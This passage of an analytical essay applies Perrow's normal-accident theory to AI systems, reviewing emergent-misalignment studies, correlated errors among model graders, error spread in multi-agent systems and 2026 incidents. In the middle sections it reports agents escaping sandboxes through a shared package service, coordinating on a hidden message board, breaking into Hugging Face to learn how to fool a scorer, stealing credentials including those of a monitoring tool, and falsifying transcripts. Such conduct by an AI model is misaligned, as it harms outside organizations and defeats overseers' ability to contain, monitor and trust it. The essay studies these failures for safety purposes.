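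GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both runs, which used different random seeds (numbers that set the chance details of training). The table shows the five models with a statistically significant effect in at least one run. "Extra misalignment" is the difference between the two copies in points on the ten-point scale.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Extra misalignment, first run | Extra misalignment, second run | Share of the coding task learned before the effect appeared |
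|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

The effect tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67). If that pattern holds, a developer who tests a dataset on a small model could miss a side effect that appears only in the large one. Even testing on the intended model might miss it, since three of the five showed a clear effect in one run but not the other.

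Schreiber and Goldstein regard the misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long, because in five of the seven runs with an effect, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. This supports the rating of training as loosely coupled, since staff can go back to an earlier checkpoint. But Schreiber and Goldstein could pick the right checkpoint only because they were already testing for misalignment. Before anyone knew of the effect, a developer watching the coding score would have had no reason to stop. Stopping early also worked less well with medical training data, where it prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases.

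Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success with the training schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied it for one narrow task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned at the same or a lower training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Both results can be right, because a model may already perform a task well while its loss is still falling.

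Another of their findings counts against calling the interaction unforeseeable. The researchers could use the model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But they had already chosen those questions, and someone would still have to think of asking about violence when the training data is all code.

Domingues and colleagues think that most measurements of emergent misalignment are too crude. Studies typically use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, the measured rate depends on the grading model and its threshold for misalignment, and a model that has merely become less competent can look misaligned. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets,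 leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect.

Domingues and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways. A company that monitors a single misalignment score could see no change while one kind of bad behaviour replaced another, which is Perrow's problem of indirect information. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's runs show that results can vary a lot with the random seed, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

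Domingues and colleagues also list experiments in which apparently harmless data, such as statements of aesthetic preference, had similar effects. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already latent in the model, some that the model infers an intention from its examples, and others that the cause lies in the training process. This uncertainty fits Perrow's attribute of limited understanding well. The experiments do not amount to system accidents, however, because the researchers usually introduced a single fault, the data, and then had as much time as they liked to study its effects.

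### Whether one model can check another

Using one model to check another is worthwhile only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using their published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the corresponding figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

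A checking model that got a question wrong itself approves another model's wrong answer 60 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, which is evidence of common-mode failure. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low standard, though, because the wrong options in an exam are rarely equally plausible. People who answered wrongly would also tend to choose the same ones. Strong models may agree more because the few questions they miss have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, in which case two models could be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes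 from the models rather than the exam.

Researchers tested what happens when one model grades others. The grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated more accurate models, because it could not recognise a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. A company that uses its older, trusted model to check a more capable new one would therefore underestimate the new model, and might reject good work and learn to ignore the checker.

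In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random to rank the same real résumés, about 20 percent got none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuited to the job. But the gap is still very large, which shows that applicants get little protection from firms using different models.

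The models in these studies are now old. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that also accounts for a model's confidence in each answer, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, today's models are worse at catching one another's mistakes than the ones Kim and colleagues studied, although they also make fewer mistakes.

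Shared errors also matter for the experiments themselves, because most use models as graders. Domingues and colleagues used two graders from different families to avoid the bias of either one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, Yu, Lu and colleagues chose a cheap grader by comparing its scores with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The two reference models agreed closely about factual errors (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about invented claims (0.75). Such agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if the graders share blind spots. The problem is probably smaller for emergent misalignment, because a death threat is easier to recognise than a wrong date, and because a constant bias largely cancels out when one grader scores both the changed model and its control.

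Reliability engineers have begun to recommend redundancy for AI agents, as they do for other machines. In *Looking Forward* (2025), a book chapter that reports no new measurements, Xing and Lin suggest that agents cross-check conclusions using "different independent mechanisms". Given Kim's evidence, it would not be safe to treat two language models from different companies as independent. A calculator, a database or a test that runs the code would be a better second mechanism where the task allows.

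### How far errors travel between agents

A multi-agent system divides a task among agents that pass messages to one another. One may plan, another search for facts and a third check the result. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of such systems at work in seven software frameworks. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: faults in the system's design, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and inadequate checking of results.

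Few of the failures behind the 86.7 percent failure rate resemble Perrow's accidents. An agent that does not check its work, for example, has simply done its job badly. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, reports an extreme and even simpler case. A framework called AgentVerse, running on a small Qwen model, had to begin by listing the agents it wanted in a set format. On two of three sets of questions, more than half of its failures happened because the output was in the wrong format and the system never produced an answer. The system was tightly coupled in Perrow's terms, because it had a fixed sequence and no substitute for a failed step, but the fault was a component failure that a programmer could understand from the error log.

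*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that allows one failed run to have several interacting causes, which is closer to Perrow's theory. But it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, just as Perrow's reports covered only accidents. Agents may misunderstand one another just as often in runs that succeed, and without those runs nobody can tell which misunderstandings contribute to failure.

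Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing the errors themselves. They arranged agents in six ways, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh, and ran each arrangement on three Qwen models. The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In some runs, the researchers put a factual error into the material that all the agents received, and in others they gave it to only one agent. They also ran every question without an added error for comparison.

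An error in the shared material reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error given to only one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. This smaller drop is the best evidence here that agents can buffer one another against errors, since the others still had the correct facts and either corrected the mistake or outvoted it. When all the agents had the same false information, adding more of them gave little protection, as with safeguards that share a cause of failure. But a committee of people would also do badly with a false document, so the result reflects the arrangement more than any special weakness of AI.

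The largest of the three models was the most accurate in undisturbed runs, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The effect of a shared error also depended on how the agents were arranged. One older Qwen model's accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34 to 28 percent when the agents worked in rounds of feedback. Even without the error, both of these systems failed most of the time.

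*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on six common frameworks in which a single false statement could cause widespread failure. Yu's study found that a local error caused only small losses, but those figures are averages, while Xie and colleagues were designing an attack, and an attacker looks for the statement and position that do the most damage. Both results can hold because a system can absorb most random mistakes and still be fragile at one point, which an average would not show.

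One weakness they identify is "consensus inertia", the difficulty of correcting a group that has already agreed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen among agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, an agent held a correct minority view but gave it up when its peers criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones passed on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both groups had a step that should have caught errors. In the first case, that step removed the right answer, a small example of Perrow's point that a safeguard can itself cause trouble. These individual cases do not show whether peer criticism does more harm than good overall.

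Xie and colleagues limited the spread of errors by adding a buffer, a program that sits between the agents and traces where each claim came from, without changing how the agents were connected. To test a repair method, Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents' functions, which lowered accuracy to about 17 percent, and then restored one agent's original instructions. When the method chose which agent to restore, accuracy rose to about 31 percent, close to the undamaged system's 32 percent.

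The method behind that choice challenges the view that interactions between agents can't be predicted. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements along the paths that messages took between agents. The combined model ranked experimental conditions by how strongly an error would affect the final output. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the connections. The model was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their exact size. It also needed a list of which agents send messages to which others, which the researchers had because they had fixed the connections themselves. Yu's experiments did not include agents with access to a shell, which can make connections missing from any such list.

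## Accident reports from AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident with a timeline and a repair plan. Agents built on models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI also attacked real organizations during tests by an outside firm. These incidents are better evidence of what happens when agents can make unplanned connections than the laboratory experiments are.

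### The shared package service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public products from helping with such work, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and the other agents.

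Agents often need packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from public websites. To supply them without giving the sandboxes access to those websites, OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store, inside its research network. Many agents used the same login. The service was what Perrow calls a common-mode connection. It both supplied packages and served as a containment measure, and it linked sandboxes that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

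Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to stop users from seeing or contacting one another. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked at OpenAI's offices at its invitation.

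Agents began to use this gap during training. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

### Warnings and decisions

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
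|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another in the package service | No reported response |
| About May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service and searched the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
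| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' logins |
| July 6–7 | – | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known flaws and resumed the cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No reported response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response from OpenAI |
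| July 16–17 | – | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the runs |
| July 20–21 | – | OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

On June 27 the alarm worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. Staff then let the run continue. This was partly excusable because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, so an alert during one is weaker evidence of a problem than it would be elsewhere. The pressure gauge at Bhopal had become uninformative in a similar way. But the responders had investigated further and found activity that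 was not part of the test.

Information about the message board also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI admits that in early July those leaders were not aware of its existence or significance. That may be why the repair dealt mainly with the flaws and the shared login. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents had reached the internet by another route.

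Rebuilding the service could not undo what the models had learned. The internal research model that drove most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for getting round a missing or broken tool, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says this training may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour.

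A fault in the training environment may have reached the July evaluation through the model's parameters, although staff had repaired the environment in between. The evidence for this is a correlation that OpenAI found in hindsight. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed the same kind of hidden path, which is hard to see on any diagram of the network. METR wants investigators to run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to find out what it contributed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a test could show whether a model trained without the message board would still have looked for one.

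### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way.

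The investigators understand that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the agents could simply have handed in their answers. Much of the attack therefore stemmed from a safeguard that was described in a published paper but absent from OpenAI's system, and nobody could reasonably have predicted that in detail. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

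Tasks that were too hard also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and assigned work to others, which sometimes passed parts of it on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the rest. The damage was limited, although the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the only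 customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmarks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Perrow's test

The complexity of the failures strongly supports calling this a system accident. They came from all six sources that Perrow lists. OpenAI's design had many agents share one service and one login, and the equipment had flaws that its makers did not know about. The benchmark, a supply in Perrow's sense, contained tasks that were probably impossible. Procedures did not clearly define when to stop a run if agents behaved oddly, and the operators on call let the run continue. The environment included valid Hugging Face logins exposed on public websites.

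The way these failures combined is better evidence for Perrow's theory than their number. OpenAI had installed the package service partly to keep agents away from the internet, but the agents used it to get out and to communicate. Perrow's example of the Fermi reactor showed only that safety equipment can start a component failure accident. At OpenAI, a containment measure was part of an interaction between several failures, which is closer to what he claimed.

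Tight coupling is much harder to find. The break-in at Hugging Face came forty-six days after forbidden internet access was first seen, two weeks after the June alert, and four days after the decision to resume. An evaluation can be delayed, and although OpenAI would have lost time and computing power by stopping this one, no customer depended on the result and nothing would have overheated.

OpenAI's staff had time to intervene between July 8 and July 13, but nobody there knew they needed to. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. A person could not have approved each one, but somebody watching the run would have had plenty of time to stop it. The staff at Texas City in 1969 also had time to act but lacked information.

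On July 19, by contrast, the alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of one of the machines that ran the package service, and created a new administrator account. The stolen credentials included some for the monitoring tool itself, so the agents might have been able to interfere with the next alarm. The system was tightly coupled in practice, because the agents advanced faster than the staff could respond. It would have been much more loosely coupled with a response time of half an hour, so the coupling depended on how OpenAI had organized its response as well as on the speed of the agents.

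The July break-in was therefore complex but loosely coupled most of the time, and it was not a normal accident by Perrow's strict standard. He did not consider Bhopal a normal accident either, because people there had made large mistakes. The escape in May fits his theory better. Nobody is known to have foreseen that a package store could serve as a message board, no one had yet ignored a warning, and the harm was slight. It led to a serious accident because people learned of it and carried on.

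Perrow's test assumes that failures combine by chance, but here the agents were pursuing a goal, and they tested the safeguards until some combination failed. A flaw like the one that remained after July 7 might have stayed harmless for years in an ordinary software company.

#### Foreseeable or unexpected

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The Los Angeles Times' *California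 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also called the attack a "warning shot".

Each side stands to gain from its own description, as Union Carbide and the victims' lawyers did from theirs. "Rare" is the harder word to defend. More than a fifth of the tasks had never had a solution, OpenAI wants its models to be persistent, and the agents had been exchanging messages since May. All three conditions were present for weeks. A METR report published in May had also documented 44 earlier cases of agents from the major developers acting against their users' intentions, some by leaving their sandboxes.

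"Entirely foreseeable" goes too far in the other direction. By June 27 OpenAI had every reason to expect another escape, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that agents would attack Hugging Face to study a check that did not exist. To prevent the attack, OpenAI only needed to expect an escape. Staff could have stopped the run without knowing where the agents would go, just as the managers at Bhopal could have kept the tank cold without understanding the whole chain of causes. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

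### OpenAI's corrective measures

OpenAI first removed connections by taking Artifactory out of the research environment where the agents ran and narrowing outgoing network access. It also required high-risk work to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate a program more firmly from the real computer beneath. Each high-risk sandbox now has two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines, so that a single failure should not open both. These are the sort of changes Perrow recommended, and they reduce complexity as well as adding protection.

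The new monitoring rules address the decision of June 27. Automated monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. This change would also be consistent with research on normalization of deviance.

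OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging a case it had already studied closely, and the June alert did not prevent the breach two weeks later. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that agents were less than 1 percent as likely to attack outside systems when they used the instructions and software of its Codex coding product. These tests used the same benchmark, so they don't show how agents would behave on an unfamiliar task.

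A later incident is a better test because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. In its complaint, California says that an agent left its sandbox during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff or software detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened, according to International Business Times UK. If the state's account is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, when it took days. The response still took twice as long as the one hour that the two half-hour limits in OpenAI's plan would allow in total. In August, OpenAI had said that it was still building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers an alert.

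According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. How an event is classified affects who responds. A security team looks for an intruder, and on June 27 the responders found only OpenAI's own agents. That may have made the activity seem less urgent, though OpenAI has not given the on-call staff's reasons.

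### One testing firm and four laboratories

The other breaches began more simply, with a configuration error in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees that measures how well AI models can hack before release. Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe test environment and instructs it to attack a fictional target. In several tests, the error left the models connected to the real internet, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. One OpenAI model then broke into a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which Irregular had no part.

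Anthropic has published the most detail. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In four of the runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target and gained access to a database. In the fifth, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application.

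The models' instructions wrongly told them that they had no internet access (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model saw evidence that the target was real but continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the test. The model that published the package also considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. Like the operators at Three Mile Island who trusted the panel light, these models relied on a statement of what somebody had intended.

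Most of these cases are component failure accidents. Someone left a connection open, and a model that had been told to hack did so. Any engineer who knew of the open connection could have predicted the result, at least in outline. The software package case is closer to an unplanned interaction. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. When the scanner ran the model's code, it exposed its own login details, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. A protective device had spread the harm, and Irregular and Anthropic had probably not thought of that company.

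The breaches at all four developers involved the same vendor, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and later included Google's. This is a common-mode failure across an industry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing firm has a 1 in 20 chance each year of leaving its network open. All four developers would be affected in the same year about once in 160,000 years if each used a different firm, but about once in 20 years if they shared one. Sharing a firm does not raise the average number of developers affected, and a single repair can protect them all, but the failures happen at the same time.

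For the same reason, the four disclosures together count as roughly one independent piece of evidence that laboratories contain their models badly. They provide more evidence about the models, since systems from different developers all attacked real targets once the connection was open.

How often models do this is uncertain. Anthropic's review found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Most accident reports don't give a total like this, but the total includes many runs in which a model may never have had a reason to go online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions online 19 times in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*. Neither figure is a general rate, because the tests were different and many unauthorized actions fall far short of a break-in.

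### What the companies left out

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, so the account of July 9 to 13 has a source outside OpenAI. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Investigators from METR and Redwood did the only outside study of the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's only payment for the work was about $400,000 in computing credits, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove any information that was not already public. They wrote that they had disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

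The limits of the investigation matter most for the question of coupling. In a post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs as outside the investigators' scope. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source on the decisions of June 27 and July 7, on which the case against a system accident depends, and its report gives no reasons for either. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored, so these admissions are probably reliable, but it has more reason to leave other warnings out.

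The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, so that a command appeared to do something it had not done. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both claims can be true only if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts.

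Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. If OpenAI told them to use any means, or did not forbid them to leave the sandbox, part of the cause would be an ordinary error in procedure. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's systems.

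Irregular published an account on August 14 but gave no total for the real-world attacks its tests had caused. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the account heavy on "marketing spin". A week earlier, Irregular had declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. The company had informed the four developers in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately. Google was the last to do so, about seven weeks after the first developer. During that time, other laboratories and testing firms could not know how widely the same error had spread.

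The number of incidents at OpenAI is also in dispute. California alleges that the company had made only 27 cases public but told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count depends on how OpenAI defines a loss of control, which need not involve an attack. In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI would continue to share information with the state. The 50 or more unpublished cases may include near misses, in which an agent left its sandbox and a safeguard or an attentive employee stopped it. Such cases would show how often OpenAI's defences work.

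## What "inevitable" means and what policy follows from it

Perrow's claim that an accident is inevitable could mean that some accident will happen eventually, that it will happen soon, or that it will be a catastrophe. He defends only the first without qualification. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, and he adds that system accidents are uncommon, even rare. But a government deciding whether to close a plant, move it or leave it alone needs to know how soon an accident is likely and how bad it could be.

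### How soon and how bad

A system accident can be nearly certain across an industry but very unlikely at any one plant. Suppose a type of chemical plant averages one system accident per 10,000 plant-years. A single plant that runs for 30 years has about a 0.3 percent chance of one, so its manager can reasonably expect never to see it. An industry of 1,000 such plants accumulates 30,000 plant-years over the same period, and its chance of at least one accident is about 95 percent. If one in 100 of these accidents is a catastrophe, the industry's chance of a catastrophe in those 30 years is only about 3 percent.

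If every plant-year carries the same chance *p*, the probability of at least one accident in *N* plant-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For any *p* above zero, this approaches 100 percent as *N* grows. The same is true of burst pipes and meteorite strikes, so this kind of certainty comes from unlimited time, not from complexity or coupling. Perrow's distinctive claim is that no amount of effort can reduce *p* to zero in a complex, tightly coupled system. Even if he is right, effort can be worthwhile. Reducing *p* to a tenth of its value would leave an accident "inevitable" in the long run, but would cut the industry's 30-year chance of at least one accident from 95 to 26 percent.

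The chance may also fall over time. If it is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that the accident ever happens is only about 19 percent. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled improved by becoming more linear or more loosely coupled. The jet engine is less complex, in his sense, than the piston engine it replaced. But growth can cancel out such progress. Perrow expected the expansion of air travel to keep producing catastrophic crashes even though flying had become very safe for each passenger.

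### The objection about time

Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia objected in 2009 that calling an accident inevitable has no practical use without a time scale. (Samir Shrivastava is not the Paul Shrivastava who wrote about Bhopal.) They used the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes that move and change size. The holes in all the slices will eventually line up, but perhaps not until long after the system has shut down. The single plant in the example above would run for an average of 10,000 years before having an accident.

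Perrow replied in a short commentary, which his three critics summarise in their rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009). By their account, he said that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, and that normal accidents will occur whether or not staff follow high reliability practices. He thought his analyses of air transport and the chemical industry had made it obvious that time was irrelevant.

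Perrow's reply does not answer the objection. A plant's heat exchangers may link its subsystems just as closely in its first year as in its twentieth, but the chance of an accident still depends on how many years the plant runs. Complexity and coupling are also less fixed than his reply suggests. The managers at Bhopal tightened the coupling when they switched off the refrigeration, and Perrow himself says that experience can make a process simpler.

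Perrow also argued in 1984 that there had been so few catastrophic reactor accidents because large reactors had not been running long enough. *Book Review*, Ohio University's course summary of his book, reports that the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 with reactors as large as that one. Frontier AI has an even shorter relevant record, because developers replace their models so quickly that most experience is with systems that are no longer the most capable.

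The objection is weaker for a technology in very heavy use than for a single plant. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one agent run in a million causes a serious accident and a company carries out 10,000 runs a day. The company then has an even chance of at least one serious accident within about 70 days. Nobody knows the real rate, but at rates like this, an accident that is inevitable in Perrow's sense is also likely to happen soon.

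People inside an organization may disagree widely about such a rate. Managers of the early space shuttle program estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight or lower, while the engineers and technicians closer to the equipment estimated it at about 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If NASA had launched a shuttle every day, it would have lost one about every 270 years at the managers' figure and one every three to seven months at the engineers' figures.

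*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* concludes that the theory probably cannot be refuted but that people should teach and use it anyway, because society does not act as if it accepts even a truism about technological failure. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect safety. But a regulator with time to inspect only one of two plants cannot use a truism to work out which is more likely to have an accident.

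### Why there has been only one Bhopal

Perrow later wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that hundreds of chemical plants with Bhopal's catastrophic potential had existed for decades, but there had been only one Bhopal. He concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, for much the same reason that system accidents are rare: many things have to come together. The plant must release a large quantity of toxic or explosive material, and the wind must carry it towards people or a spark must ignite it. The people must live close by, in homes that let the gas in, with no warning and no knowledge that it is poisonous. The plant's emergency response must also be poor.

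If any one of these conditions is missing, an accident need not become a catastrophe. Perrow illustrates the value of a warning with two dams. Nobody warned the people below the Vaiont dam in Italy, and by his figure 3,000 died. People below the Teton dam in Idaho had a few hours' warning, and only a few died.

The 1985 release at Institute, West Virginia, lacked several of the conditions. The gas was less toxic than MIC and the wind was favourable, so the accident sent only about 135 people to hospital, according to Perrow (2011). Union Carbide promised to store only as much MIC as it needed, but soon resumed storing large amounts. Perrow suspects that good luck generally leads companies to return to risky practices in this way, and that the difficulty of killing thousands of people at once may be an important reason "elites" keep building risky systems.

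His best evidence is a US government count, which he takes from a 1989 newspaper report, of 17 releases in 20 years with Bhopal's catastrophic potential. None became a comparable disaster, so such releases do not usually kill thousands. But 17 releases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each had a 16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did.

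With 17 releases every 20 years, the United States would have a disaster on the scale of Bhopal about every seven years if 16 percent of releases became one, and about every 120 years if 1 percent did. The record is compatible with both rates, but a government would respond to them very differently.

The calculation also assumes that the releases were independent and comparable, which is only partly true. The wind changes daily, but the distance between a plant and the nearest houses stays the same until someone builds closer. Adding Bhopal as an eighteenth case, to get a risk of 1 in 18, would not help, because the other 17 releases were all American and comparable releases elsewhere would still be missing.

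A future accident can be worse than any so far. When Perrow wrote his book, the deadliest chemical plant accident he knew of was a 1921 explosion in Germany that killed 550 people. The gas leak at Bhopal soon killed several times as many.

#### Counterparts in AI

Most of Perrow's conditions have some counterpart in the use of AI agents.

| What a chemical catastrophe needs | Nearest counterpart for AI agents |
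|---|---|
| A large quantity of toxic or explosive material | A model capable of serious damage, with many copies running or wide access |
| Wind towards people, or a spark | A route to systems that many people depend on |
| People nearby in homes that let the gas in | Organizations with exposed logins or unrepaired software |
| No warning or knowledge of the danger | Victims who do not know that an agent is in their systems |
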